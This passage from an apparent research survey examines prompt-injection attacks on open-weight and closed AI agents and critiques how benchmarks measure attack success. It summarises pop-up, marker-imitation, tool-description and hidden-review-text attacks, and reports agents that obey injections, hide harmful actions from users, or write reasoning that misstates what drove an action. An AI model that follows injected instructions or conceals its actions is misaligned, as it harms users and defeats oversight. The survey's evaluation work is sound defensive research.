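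Another possible explanation, which does not involve safety training, is that the tagged agents ignored the virus alert because it had nothing to do with their task, such as renaming a browser profile. The other hook condition, a harmless guess at the user's request, supports this. It lowered the tagged agent's ASR on OSWorld to 34.4%, compared with 58.3% for the virus alert. If an aversion to dangerous-sounding words were the main cause, the virus alert should have lowered ASR more.

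On VisualWebArena, the alert did cause the larger drop, from 62.1% to 1.1%, but the harmless guess alone caused a drop to 8.0%. Safety training may therefore have added to the effect without being its main cause.

Further experiments through the API could narrow down why the attack works. Researchers could test whether the channel matters by putting the alert only in the image or only in the accessibility tree, and whether the words matter by replacing it with a phrase that is equally irrelevant but harmless. To show that safety training was responsible, however, they would have to compare the model before and after that training, and normally only a closed model's developer can do that.

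The pop-up study similarly moves from a result to a conjecture about defences. A warning to ignore pop-ups had no useful effect, and Zhang and colleagues assume that the agents could not tell pop-ups from other elements on the screen. But a more specific warning, which also mentioned clicking instructions, lowered the ASR for GPT-4 Turbo as a screenshot agent from 93.3% to 52.0%. So in many steps the model could act on the difference between instructions on the screen and those from the user. It may have recognised the pop-ups all along but given them too much weight.

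Zhang and colleagues also delayed the attack until after the seventh step. The attack success rate fell to 80.4% for the screenshot agent and 88.1% for the tagged one. The researchers suggest that a history of normal steps made the agents more robust, but the later screens also differed from the earlier ones, which may account for some of the drop.

### The limit of output-only inference

These disputes often come down to whether the agent misperceived who was speaking, as Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, propose, or knew and obeyed anyway. Call the first hypothesis M and the second O. After some behaviour D, Bayes' rule gives the odds between them:

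P(M | D) / P(O | D) = [P(M) / P(O)] × [P(D | M) / P(D | O)]

If both hypotheses predict a click 90% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 1, so extra trials make the estimate of the attack success rate more precise but do not change the odds between the hypotheses. Continued clicking after a warning has the same problem, because an agent might keep clicking under either hypothesis.

An experiment on outputs can distinguish between hypotheses only when they predict different results. The specific warning about clicking instructions nearly meets this condition. An agent that could never tell the pop-up's words from the user's should not benefit from the warning, but GPT-4 Turbo did benefit on OSWorld, which is evidence against the strictest form of M. A looser form remains possible, in which the agent confuses the two sources only in some steps or only until someone warns it. Researchers can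 look for this confusion directly with white-box experiments on pop-ups, but only in open-weight agents.

An agent may also fail to click because a provider's filter stopped it. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) lists limited visibility into such internal defences among the limitations of its review.

### A closed model's prompt in open models

Researchers can get around this problem by putting a public part of a closed system into an open model. Chang, Jun and Lee (2025) did this in *ChatInject*, which studies injected text that imitates the markers a model uses to separate the user's messages from other input. Their agents called tools, such as banking and messaging functions, and did not operate a screen. An attack succeeded only if the agent carried out all the attacker's steps, so an agent that tried to follow them and failed was counted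 as resisting. Benchmarks can avoid this by measuring attempts separately.

Chang and colleagues also measured utility, the share of the user's tasks that an agent completes during an attack. They concluded that the three closed models they tested (GPT-4o, Grok-3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) kept to the user's task better than open models did. They wondered whether closed models' system prompts were responsible, so they gave Claude's system prompt, which Anthropic publishes, to two open-weight models (Alibaba's Qwen3 and Z.AI's GLM-4.5) and repeated the attack.

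Claude's prompt had little effect. Qwen3's utility was 50.9% under an ordinary injection, 28.3% under the new attack, and 32.4% under the new attack with Claude's prompt. For GLM-4.5 the same three figures were 78.4%, 67.9% and 65.8%, so the prompt slightly lowered utility. The paper's caption labels these numbers as attack success rates, but they match its utility figures.

The experiment shows only that the text of the prompt was not enough to protect these two open models. A prompt written for Claude may depend on training that only Claude has received, and Chang and colleagues measured the utility of other closed models but not Claude.

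It is also unclear how large a difference there was to explain. Chang and colleagues attacked each open model with its own markers, but for the closed models they had to borrow markers from open ones, which may have weakened the attack. Even so, GPT-4o lost 25.5 points of utility with one borrowed set, more than the 22.6 points Qwen3 lost with its own.

Chang and colleagues claim little for the substitution, reporting that they found no other mechanism behind the closed models' behaviour and that API access limited their analysis. They do suggest that many closed models use markers similar to those of open models, because attacks with borrowed markers often worked. The results for Grok-3 do not easily fit this idea. On InjecAgent, one of their two benchmarks, attacks on Grok-3 succeeded 19.7% of the time with markers from its predecessor, Grok-2, and 50.9% of the time with markers from Google's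 Gemma-3. Similarity to a model's own format may matter, but success rates alone are not enough to identify that format.

### An inference from scores to tokenisation

In *When Reject Turns into Accept*, Sahoo, Prasad and colleagues (2025) hid instructions in scientific papers and asked eight open and five closed language models to score the papers from 0 to 35. They tested 15 kinds of hidden text. With one kind, which relied on misspellings, the average score from the open model Mistral-Small rose by 13.95 points, while the scores from the closed models GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 fell by 0.18 and 0.16 points.

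Sahoo and colleagues write that this "confirms that proprietary models possess superior tokenization robustness". Their experiment did not examine tokenisation, the step that splits text into tokens. GPT-5 may have read the misspelt text correctly but refused to follow it, or ignored it when judging the paper. A provider's filter could also have produced the same result.

The paper's own results show that tokenisation is not needed to explain GPT-5's resistance. The model's acceptance rate did not change under any of the 15 kinds of hidden text, and 11 of these used persuasion or a change of context instead of disguised wording. The same reasoning would also imply that Meta's small open model, Llama 3.1, has robust tokenisation, because misspellings made it accept only about 1% more papers. But a different form of disguised text raised its acceptance rate by almost 39%.

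The comparison between open and closed models is also uneven. The open models reviewed 200 papers, while the closed models reviewed a subset of 50 in which blank conference templates made up 30% of the documents, compared with 15% in the full set. Researchers could run a better test through the API by asking each model to copy out the misspelt instruction, then comparing that instruction's effect with the effect of the same instruction spelt normally. If GPT-5 could copy the text and ignored both versions, the misspelling would not explain why the attack failed.

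### Written reasoning as evidence

An agent's written reasoning appears to offer evidence that scores and clicks don't. A harness can prompt any model to write a short thought before each action, as Zhang and colleagues' agents did. Reasoning models also produce a longer text before they answer, but where the provider withholds it, outsiders can see only the short thought.

Zhang and colleagues read 50 thoughts from successful attacks on each type of OSWorld agent and noted which parts of the pop-up they mentioned.

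| Part of the pop-up | Screenshot agents | Tagged agents |
|---|---|---|
| Hook | 2% | 62% |
| Place to click | 88% | 90% |
| "OK" banner | 52% | 6% |

About nine in ten of the thoughts repeated the pop-up's coordinates or tag, which confirms that the agents had usually read it. The thoughts are also partly consistent with the ablations. Screenshot agents mentioned the "OK" banner far more often than tagged agents did, and replacing the banner affected screenshot agents more.

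Only 2% of the screenshot agents' thoughts mentioned the hook, but replacing its summary of the user's request with a guess lowered the attack success rate from 93.3% to 53.9%. The hook evidently influenced the clicks, yet someone who read only the thoughts would have dismissed it as unimportant. Ablation is the better guide here because it tests what changes the action, whereas a thought records only what the model wrote beforehand.

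Written reasoning can also cite causes that never existed. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) describes an experiment with R1-Qwen-7B, a small open-weight reasoning model. A user asked for a haiku about a quark while the researchers planted the concept of an antibiotic in the model. In its reasoning, the model falsely wrote that the user had first asked about a quark and then corrected the topic to antibiotics. In other runs it reversed the order of the two topics, but it always ended up writing about the planted one.

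This matters for deciding whether an agent misperceived an attack or knowingly obeyed it. A closed agent that wrote "the user wants me to click OK" might be justifying a click that something else had already pushed it towards, even though the sentence reads as if it had mistaken the pop-up for the user. A coherent story about the user is therefore not enough to establish the cause. The experiment used a small model and an artificial intervention, so it does not show how often computer-use agents produce such justifications.

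Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, found a way to use reasoning without trusting what it says. They replayed agents' runs in AgentDojo, a benchmark of tool-calling tasks, up to the moment when the agent first read an injection. From there they ran the rest of the episode several times. If p(s) is the chance that the agent follows the injection from situation s, and ȳ is the overall rate at which it does so, the share of the outcome already fixed at that moment is

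V = Var[p(s)] / ȳ(1 − ȳ)

Two agents that each follow half of all injections have the same ASR but can differ in V. If an agent always obeys in half of the situations and never in the others, V is 1, because the outcome depends entirely on what it has read. V is 0 if the agent has an even chance of obeying in every situation, since the outcome then depends entirely on what happens after it reads the injection. For the open-weight model Qwen3-8B, V was 0.91 with reasoning turned off and 0.62 with it on, so what the agent had read determined less of the outcome when it reasoned.

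These results also affect how many trials an ablation needs. With reasoning on, two runs of the same task gave the same outcome in only 65% to 94% of cases, depending on the model and tasks. Korgul and colleagues ran each of their 630 combinations once per model. Their averages can still be informative, but a single run is weak evidence of whether a particular wording works on a particular task.

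Jia and colleagues also cut Qwen3-8B's reasoning short and let the model continue from that point several times. On the banking tasks, the first 30% of the reasoning resolved 36% of the uncertainty about the outcome that remained when the agent read the injection, and the first 70% resolved 62%. The reasoning text was also a useful predictor. Early in the reasoning, classifiers that read the model's internal states predicted the outcome at best marginally better than classifiers based on word frequencies. Written reasoning can therefore help predict an action even when it misstates the reason for it.

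The replay method needs no access to a model's internals, so Jia and colleagues could also apply it to a closed model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, through an API. Turning on reasoning made Gemini follow injections more often but made Qwen3 follow them less often. Gemini's reasoning text was unavailable, so they could not cut it at different points to find when the decision formed.

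## Attack benchmarks that compare open-weight and closed agents

The capability confound is the error of mistaking an agent's inability to carry out an attack for resistance to it. When GPT-4 Turbo worked from screenshots alone, it rarely clicked the "click here" pop-ups, probably because its aim was poor. In comparisons between open-weight and closed agents, this error can reverse which agents appear more resistant, since the open-weight agents are usually less capable.

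### Three factors in an attack success rate

For an attack to succeed, the agent has to meet the injection, try to do what it asks and manage to do it. The attack success rate (ASR) is therefore a product of three probabilities:

ASR = P(meets the injection) × P(attempts the attacker's goal, given that it meets the injection) × P(completes the goal, given that it attempts it)

These factors can be called exposure, obedience and completion. Exposure and completion depend heavily on the agent's skill. Obedience is closest to what people usually mean by vulnerability, but it also requires some skill, because an agent cannot obey text it does not understand.

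The numbers in this table are invented to show how the factors can mislead.

| Invented agent | Exposure | Obedience | Completion | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 24.3% |
| Open-weight | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 9.0% |

The open-weight agent looks safer but is twice as likely to obey. If it had the closed agent's skill and was still as likely to obey, its ASR would rise to 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.9, or 48.6%.

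Measuring the attempt rate, the share of trials in which the agent tries to carry out the attacker's goal, solves only part of the problem. The attempt rate equals exposure (how often the agent encounters the injection) times obedience (how often it then tries to follow it), so it would be 27% for the closed agent and 30% for the open-weight one. A researcher would also need to know each agent's exposure to see that their obedience differs twofold.

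### Attempts and successes on desktops

*RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) measured how often agents attempted the attacker's goal separately from how often they achieved it. It connected an Ubuntu desktop to copies of a forum, a chat service and a file-sharing site, and placed injections where an ordinary user could write, such as in a comment or a message. The 864 test cases combined nine user tasks with 24 attacker goals, ranging from deleting a file to sending the user's data to the attacker.

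A script checked whether each attack succeeded, and GPT-4o judged from the run's record whether the agent attempted it. In the main test, the harness opened the page with the injection before the agent took over, so exposure was close to 1. Dividing ASR by the attempt rate then gives only a rough estimate of completion, because an attack counted as successful if it worked in any of three runs.

| Agent | Attempt rate (%) | ASR (%) | ASR ÷ attempt rate |
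|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.5 | 66.2 | 0.72 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, general harness | 64.3 | 41.4 | 0.64 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, general harness | 59.0 | 39.3 | 0.67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer-use version | 74.4 | 31.2 | 0.42 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer-use version | 64.4 | 42.9 | 0.67 |
| Operator, without checks | 47.8 | 30.9 | 0.65 |
| Operator | 14.1 | 7.6 | 0.54 |

Operator was OpenAI's computer-use agent. It asked the user to approve critical actions and stopped when it suspected an injection. The "without checks" version simulates an inattentive user who approves everything.

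The computer-use version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had almost the same attack success rate (ASR) as Operator without checks, but it attempted the attack far more often. It also attempted the attack more often than the computer-use version of its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, yet had a lower ASR. The newer model was probably just better at carrying out injections, but someone who compared only the ASRs would conclude that it was more willing to follow them.

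The contrast was sharpest for data theft, which takes many steps. On the forum and the file-sharing site, no agent completed such an attack, but attempt rates ranged from 8% to 88%.

Liao and colleagues also ran 50 test cases from the beginning of the user's task, so the agents had to find the page with the injection themselves. They inspected every run by hand and counted how many attacks failed at each point. These counts are enough to calculate all three factors.

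| Agent | Exposure | Obedience | Completion | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, without checks | 39 of 50 (78%) | 23 of 39 (59%) | 21 of 23 (91%) | 42% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35 of 50 (70%) | 32 of 35 (91%) | 25 of 32 (78%) | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 39 of 50 (78%) | 30 of 39 (77%) | 24 of 30 (80%) | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 of 46 (96%) | 39 of 44 (89%) | 38 of 39 (97%) | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50 of 50 (100%) | 25 of 50 (50%) | 25 of 25 (100%) | 50% |

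The table leaves out Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose published counts add up to 47 instead of 50 and include ten runs that ended abruptly. It also leaves out Operator with its checks, which could stop a run at any stage.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6 have the same attack success rate (ASR) for different reasons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed nearly every injection it encountered but often got lost or failed to finish. Opus 4.6 never got lost, but it recognised half of the injections as attacks. Making Claude 3.7 Sonnet more skilled would make it more dangerous by removing its failures, which Opus 4.6 does not have.

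Most of the rise from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 also came from skill. If Opus 4.5 had obeyed at Opus 4's rate, its ASR would still have been about 72%. However, the samples are small. Liao and colleagues also chose these 50 cases because attacks on earlier agents had succeeded most often on them, so the rates do not describe injections in general.

All the agents in both tables are closed. Liao and colleagues considered open-weight agents but could not obtain the larger ones they wanted, and the best one available, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, struggled to open files and reach the right page. The benchmark therefore shows how large the capability confound can be among closed agents, but it omits open-weight agents, which the confound is most likely to affect.

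### An open-weight agent that tries and fails

*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tested a small open-weight computer-use agent. Its 306 test cases imitate shopping, hotel-booking, news, messaging and email sites, with the attacker's instructions visible on the screen. Three language models read the record of each run and decided by majority vote whether the agent had attempted the attack and whether it had succeeded. On 100 records that people also labelled, the vote matched the human labels 98% of the time for attempts and 95% for success.

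UI-TARS-7B attempted 78.95% of the attacks on the shopping site and 70% of those on the messaging site but completed none, so it would be the safest agent in the study by attack success rate (ASR). Cao and colleagues observed that it clicked in the wrong places and reported buttons that did not exist.

Its percentages correspond to 15 of the 19 shopping cases and 7 of the 10 messaging cases. Cao and colleagues wrote these cases for browser agents, so the other browser agents are probably the fairest comparison. The table shows those agents' results as percentages averaged over three runs.

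| Model | Weights | Shopping, attempted | Shopping, succeeded | Email, attempted | Email, succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Closed | 100 | 96.5 | 56.7 | 50.0 |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 100 | 87.7 | 45.0 | 40.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Closed | 100 | 100 | 41.7 | 36.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 100 | 96.5 | 56.7 | 46.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Open | 100 | 73.7 | 50.0 | 30.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Open | 100 | 79.0 | 56.7 | 41.7 |
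| UI-TARS-7B | Open | 79.0 | 0 | – | – |

The first six models attempted every attack on the shopping site. Their success rates differ only because some models failed to complete the attacks they attempted, and the two open-weight models failed most often. On email, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 had identical attempt rates, but DeepSeek-V3 again completed fewer attacks. In these tests, the open-weight models' lower attack success rates (ASR) don't show that they resist attacks better.

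A weak agent's attempt rate depends on how an attempt is defined. In one run, UI-TARS wrote that it should check its notes for the user's bank account number, but it went on reading messages and never opened any notes. This counts as an attempt only if stated intentions are enough. Attempt rates also depend on the user's task. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted 96.67% of the email attacks when the user had asked for replies, but 16.67% when the user had asked for a summary. Comparisons between models therefore need the same tasks and the same definition of an attempt.

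### When researchers misjudge capability

In *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, Shaw (2026) audited an existing benchmark of agents that call tools and rebuilt its harness. The agents could read and send emails, read and write files, and query a database. Before testing any attacks, Shaw gave each model ten trivial tasks that required a tool. One small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, made no valid tool calls. It wrote ordinary text instead, so every attack on it would have failed, and Shaw therefore reported its security as unmeasurable.

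The audit also found the opposite mistake in the earlier benchmark, which had described Google's open-weight Gemma 4 12B as unable to use tools. The model made valid tool calls in all ten of Shaw's tasks. It had failed in the earlier benchmark because the test environment lacked the files and emails that the tasks mentioned.

The largest correction was to Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, whose attack success rate (ASR) fell from 62.8% in the old harness to zero in 43 trials in the new one. In the old harness, 39 of the 43 injections never reached the environment. The old scoring rule also counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used a tool the attacker wanted it to use, even if the user's task required that tool. When Shaw applied both scoring rules to the same 258 recorded runs, the ASR was 21.7% under the old rule and 1.2% under the new one.

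None of the 43 attacks on Llama succeeded, and general incapacity does not seem to be the reason. The model opened the content with the injection in 41 trials and still completed the legitimate part of the task 72% of the time. However, the injections were subtle and required several steps, and Shaw warns that a cruder or better-adapted attack might work. One of the same 43 attacks succeeded against the closed GPT-5.6-Terra. With so few trials, zero successes is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 8%, so we cannot rank the two models from this audit.

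Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When the Manual Lies*, drew the capability conclusion without measuring capability in this way. They studied the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. Each tool has a written description that tells the agent how to use it, and an attacker can hide instructions in that description. Liu and colleagues tested eight models on 32 such attacks, with five runs each, and checked the test computer's files and logs for the effects.

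GPT-4o had the highest average attack success rate, at 99.7%, and Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-32B had the lowest, at 72.3%. Liu and colleagues call this a "Paradox of Capability", in which models that follow instructions more carefully are easier to exploit. They write that weaker models such as Qwen3-32B sometimes "failed safely" because they could not follow the attack's complex instructions.

That explanation is plausible, but the other results leave it uncertain. Qwen3-32B completed 98% of the users' own requests, more than either Claude model or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its ASR was only 15% for attacks designed to run commands, but 96% for those designed to misuse files, compared with 64% for Claude Sonnet 4. A general lack of skill would not produce this pattern. The command attacks may have been especially hard to carry out, or Qwen3-32B may have been less willing to run commands that the user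 had not requested.

Exposure is unlikely to explain the difference, because an agent reads the tool descriptions while it plans. Liu and colleagues would have needed to measure how often agents attempted the commands to separate obeying them from completing them. In a second test, the user could ask Qwen3-32B to carry out the same command sequence. If it usually succeeded, inability would be a poor explanation for the 15%.

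### Does vulnerability rise with capability?

If attacks fail mainly because agents lack skill, they should succeed more often against more capable agents. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports no clear relationship of this kind in a large public competition. In the competition, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. The agents called tools, wrote code or operated a screen. An attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and did not mention it in its final message to the user.

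ASR ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are low partly because they include every failed draft a participant tried. Dziemian and colleagues found a correlation of −0.31 (p = 0.3) between ASR and scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. More capable models were slightly less vulnerable on average, but with 13 models this could easily be chance. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.74 to 0.29, so the true correlation could be strongly negative or modestly positive.

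Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on GPQA Diamond, but the attack success rate was 8.5% for Gemini and 4.8% for Kimi. Within the Claude 4.5 family, the more capable models were more robust, with rates of 1.3% for Haiku, 1.0% for Sonnet and 0.5% for Opus.

The competition's design probably explains part of the difference from RedTeamCUA. Each trial began with a prepared conversation that already contained the injection, so the agent didn't have to find it. The harmful action was also close to what the agent was already doing, such as marking an email as read, and would rarely have been too difficult. ASR therefore mainly reflected whether the agent obeyed the injection and could hide the action. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16%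 of attempts and met the requirements for its final message in about 53% of those cases. Greater capability could still increase ASR in longer attacks, where the agent has to find the injection and complete many steps.

Participants could choose which models to attack, so some models faced more skilled attackers than others. Dziemian and colleagues partly corrected for this by running the same 2,679 successful attacks against every model, apart from the screen-based ones that some models could not process. The attacks worked 53% of the time on the open-weight Qwen3-VL-235B, 51% on Amazon's closed Nova 1 Premier, 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5. Open-weight models were generally more vulnerable than the Claude and GPT families, but some closed models were nearly as vulnerable as the worst open-weight one.

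None of the attacks in the set that had worked on Qwen3-VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5, but the 44 that had worked on Opus succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. A benchmark built only from attacks that worked on open-weight models could therefore make the strongest closed agent look immune.

The competition provides little evidence about computer use by open-weight models as a group. Three of the four that took part could not process images, so only Qwen3-VL was tested on the screen-based scenarios.

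*Mobile Probe* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also reports a result that is hard to reconcile with the idea that weak agents are safe. The researchers tested three agents on Android phones: the closed Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same model combined with a small open-weight model that locates buttons, and the open-weight GUI-Owl-1.5-8B. The attacks appeared as text in messages or as fake dialog boxes. For each agent, the researchers observed the route it took through a task, placed the injection on that route and improved the wording over up to 15 rounds.

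As expected, the weaker agent, GUI-Owl, encountered the injection less often than Gemini when a human expert chose a fixed position for it. GUI-Owl missed it in 22.9% of cases and Gemini in 13.3%. Adapting the position to each agent's route reduced these figures to 6.0% and 4.8%. With exposure nearly equal, simple templates from earlier benchmarks succeeded about five times as often against GUI-Owl (34.5%) as against Gemini (6.8%).

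The difference disappeared when Jin and colleagues used their full method, which reached an ASR of 85.1% against both. An attack that adapts for 15 rounds tests whether some wording works, while a fixed template tests how easily an agent is compromised, so the two tests can rank agents differently without contradicting each other.

Jin and colleagues also looked separately at the tasks that each agent failed without any attack. The attack success rate was higher on these tasks, though it should have been lower if being unable to do a task protected agents.

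| Agent | User tasks completed without an attack (%) | ASR on all tasks (%) | ASR on tasks failed without an attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.6 | 85.1 | 90.3 |
| Gemini with a small model for locating buttons | 56.6 | 86.3 | 97.2 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 26.5 | 85.1 | 87.4 |

They suggest that an agent struggling with a task is less sure what to do and so more likely to follow instructions on the screen. Similarly, agents in the pop-up study tended to ignore a pop-up when the next step was obvious.

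However, the scoring may have produced some or all of the difference. About a third of the attacks aimed to make the user's task fail, and for the text-based ones, the scoring program counted any failure as a success for the attacker. An agent that would have failed anyway could therefore look as if it had obeyed the attack. Separate figures for attacks that steal or change data would avoid this problem.

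### CAISI's comparison of DeepSeek and US models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's standards agency NIST, has compared open-weight and closed models on agent hijacking, NIST's term for indirect prompt injection. CAISI found that agents based on R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model it tested, were on average 12 times more likely than US frontier models to follow malicious instructions.

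This metric is a ratio of two rates, so it does not show how high either rate is. Rates of 12% and 1% give the same result as rates of 60% and 5%. The ratio also does not separate attempts from completed attacks.

Weaker capability is unlikely to explain why DeepSeek agents were hijacked more often than US ones. CAISI found that the best US model outperformed the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more software engineering and cybersecurity tasks. If lack of skill had affected the hijacking results, it should have made the DeepSeek agents look safer, because an agent that obeys malicious instructions can still fail to carry them out. The true difference in obedience could therefore be even larger than the reported one.

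The choice of closed models limits how far CAISI's result generalizes. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports that CAISI compared DeepSeek with three OpenAI models and one from Anthropic. In the public competition, the Claude and GPT families were among the most robust, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, also a closed model, had a higher ASR than every open-weight model. CAISI's ratio therefore compares DeepSeek with two unusually resistant families, and a comparison with Gemini could have given a very different result.

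CAISI's published hijacking tests mainly cover tool-calling agents. According to NIST, the centre extended the AgentDojo benchmark with attacks such as sending all of a user's cloud files to a stranger, and released the code. Such results provide little evidence of how an agent handles instructions it sees in a screenshot.

### Separating resistance from inability

The simplest safeguard is to check an agent's capability before attacking it. Shaw's ten tool-use tasks are an easy way to do this, and Liao and colleagues confirmed that their agents could complete the user tasks without an injection. Basic checks like these can exclude agents too weak to give meaningful results, but they can't show that the remaining agents can carry out a long attack. To test that, researchers would have to give the agents the attacker's steps as an ordinary, harmless assignment.

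Starting the agent at the injection removes differences in navigation, but it may also change how the agent behaves. In the 50 cases that Liao and colleagues tested both ways, attacks on Operator without checks succeeded 94% of the time when it started at the injection and 42% of the time when it started from the beginning. They attribute such drops largely to limited capability, but only 13 of Operator's 29 failures in the longer test came from getting lost or leaving the attack unfinished. In the other 16, it ignored the injection.

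A history of normal steps may have made the agent harder to distract, as Zhang and colleagues suggested for their delayed pop-ups. The counting rule may also have contributed, because an attack with a 30% chance of working in a single run has about a 66% chance of working at least once in three runs.

Attempt rates give more direct evidence of obedience if researchers also report exposure. These rates depend on a judgement of what counts as an attempt, so it helps to publish the definition and check a sample of the labels by hand.

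A stricter approach is to test attacks only on tasks that the agent can complete without them. In *AgentLSD*, Golinelli, Drago and colleagues (2026) argue for this using security puzzles in which an agent has to break into a small website and find a hidden code. They added misleading material to the sites, such as fake administrator pages and false confirmations, without changing the correct solution. If a model solves the clean puzzle and then fails the altered one, the added material is a likely cause. If the model never solves the clean puzzle, its failure on the altered one is not evidence that the attack worked.

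Golinelli and colleagues began with six models and 11 puzzles. They dropped the two weakest models, both open-weight, and the four hardest puzzles, then reported results for the five puzzles that models solved most often. Among the remaining open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B kept almost all its successes, while GPT-OSS-120B lost roughly half to two-thirds of its successes under the two most harmful types of trap.

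Golinelli and colleagues conclude that agents that perform better without traps are also more robust to them, but their scores support this only loosely. On the five reported puzzles, DeepSeek-V4 Flash succeeded in 24 of 25 trials without traps and Gemma in 22, yet the traps harmed DeepSeek more. GPT-5 succeeded in all 25 and still failed some trials with traps, although it faced only the traps that had most affected the open-weight models.

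Testing an agent only on tasks it can already do introduces selection bias. Those tasks are easy for it, so the next step is often clear and a distraction may be less likely to divert it. If agents are more suggestible on tasks that are hard for them, as Jin and colleagues suspect, the restriction makes them look safer than they would be in use. It leaves out the most information about weak agents, because it excludes more of their tasks. In Jin and colleagues' phone tests, it would keep only about a quarter of the cases for GUI-Owl and just over half for Gemini.

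Researchers then have to choose which tasks to compare. If they test each agent on all the tasks it can complete, Gemini faces harder tasks than GUI-Owl, and a difference in attack success rate (ASR) may come from the tasks. If they use only the tasks both agents can complete, the weaker agent's abilities limit the test, and the results don't cover the demanding work for which people would choose the stronger one.

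Chance adds another distortion. Suppose an agent has a true success rate of 20% on a task, and researchers keep the task if the agent succeeds at least once in five clean trials. Among the tasks that pass, the average recorded success rate will be

0.20 ÷ (1 − 0.80⁵) ≈ 0.30

When the researchers run these tasks again, the average will fall to about 20% even if the added material has no effect. In that case, the apparent ten-point loss comes entirely from selecting the luckier results. The error is small for tasks that an agent almost always completes, and researchers can avoid it by choosing the tasks with one set of clean trials and measuring the baseline with a new set.

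## White-box experiments on open-weight agents that call tools

Benchmarks can separate an agent's willingness to obey an injection from its ability to carry it out, but researchers need the weights to see what happens inside the model when it obeys. Much of this white-box work uses tool-calling agents, which read only text, so researchers know exactly which part of the input the attacker wrote and can follow its effect through the model.

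### Four ways to use the weights

A language model represents each token of its input as a list of several thousand numbers, called the hidden state. Each layer of the model adjusts this state in turn. The symbol h denotes the state at one layer and one token. The last token before the reply matters most, because the model computes the first token of the reply from the state there.

Tokens get information from one another through attention. In an attention layer, the token at position t gives each token s that it can read a score a(t,s), and the scores become weights:

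α(t,s) = exp a(t,s) / Σᵤ exp a(t,u)

The token then takes in information from the others in proportion to these weights. The weights add up to 1, so when an injection gets more attention, something else, such as the user's request, gets less.

A linear probe tests what researchers can read from a state. They collect states from labelled examples, for instance of instructions and of data, and fit a list of weights w and a constant b so that

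P(instruction) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Researchers then test the probe on new examples. The usual score is AUROC, the chance that the probe rates a random instruction above a random piece of data. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. A high score means the model's internal state contains enough information to work out the label. But the model may never use that information, and the probe may have picked up on something that correlates with the label, such as punctuation.

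Activation patching copies a state hᴰ from a donor run into a recipient run at the same layer and token. If the outcome changes, that state carries something that can determine it. But a full state holds every difference between the two inputs, so the test doesn't identify the one that mattered. Researchers can narrow it down by exchanging only the part of the state that lies along one direction d, a list of numbers with length 1:

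h → h + [d·(hᴰ − h)] d

Attention knockout blocks the direct flow of information from the injection to a chosen token t in a given layer. It sets the attention score a(t,s) to −∞ for every injected token s, which reduces the corresponding attention weights to zero. If the agent then stops obeying the injection, its obedience depended on that connection in that run. The injection may still be responsible if the agent continues to obey, because other tokens and earlier layers can pass on the same information.

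Steering pushes the state without a donor:

h → h + c·d

where c sets the strength. A change in behaviour shows that the model responds to the push, though not that it uses the direction when nobody intervenes. A strong push can also create states that no real input would produce, so researchers compare it with pushes in random directions. *Who is In Charge?*, a study of conflicts between instructions from different sources, shows why this matters. Steering strengthened whichever instruction the model seemed to prefer, whether it came from the system prompt or the user, and random directions increased compliance too.

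### Reading whether text is an instruction or data

In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model's hidden states distinguish a command the user wants carried out from the same command inside material the user wants processed. In one prompt, the user asks the model to execute a request to add 24 and 76, and in another, to summarize a note containing the same words. They call this difference the text's source role. They combined 60 commands, six families of phrasing, two roles and two formats (with and without quotation marks) into 1,440 prompts each for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

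The strictest test reversed the link between role and quotation marks after the probe was trained, so a probe that relied on the marks would fail. The probe's AUROC was 0.924 for Qwen and 0.918 for Llama. A classifier given only surface features, such as length and punctuation, scored 0.508, so the probe had detected something beyond format.

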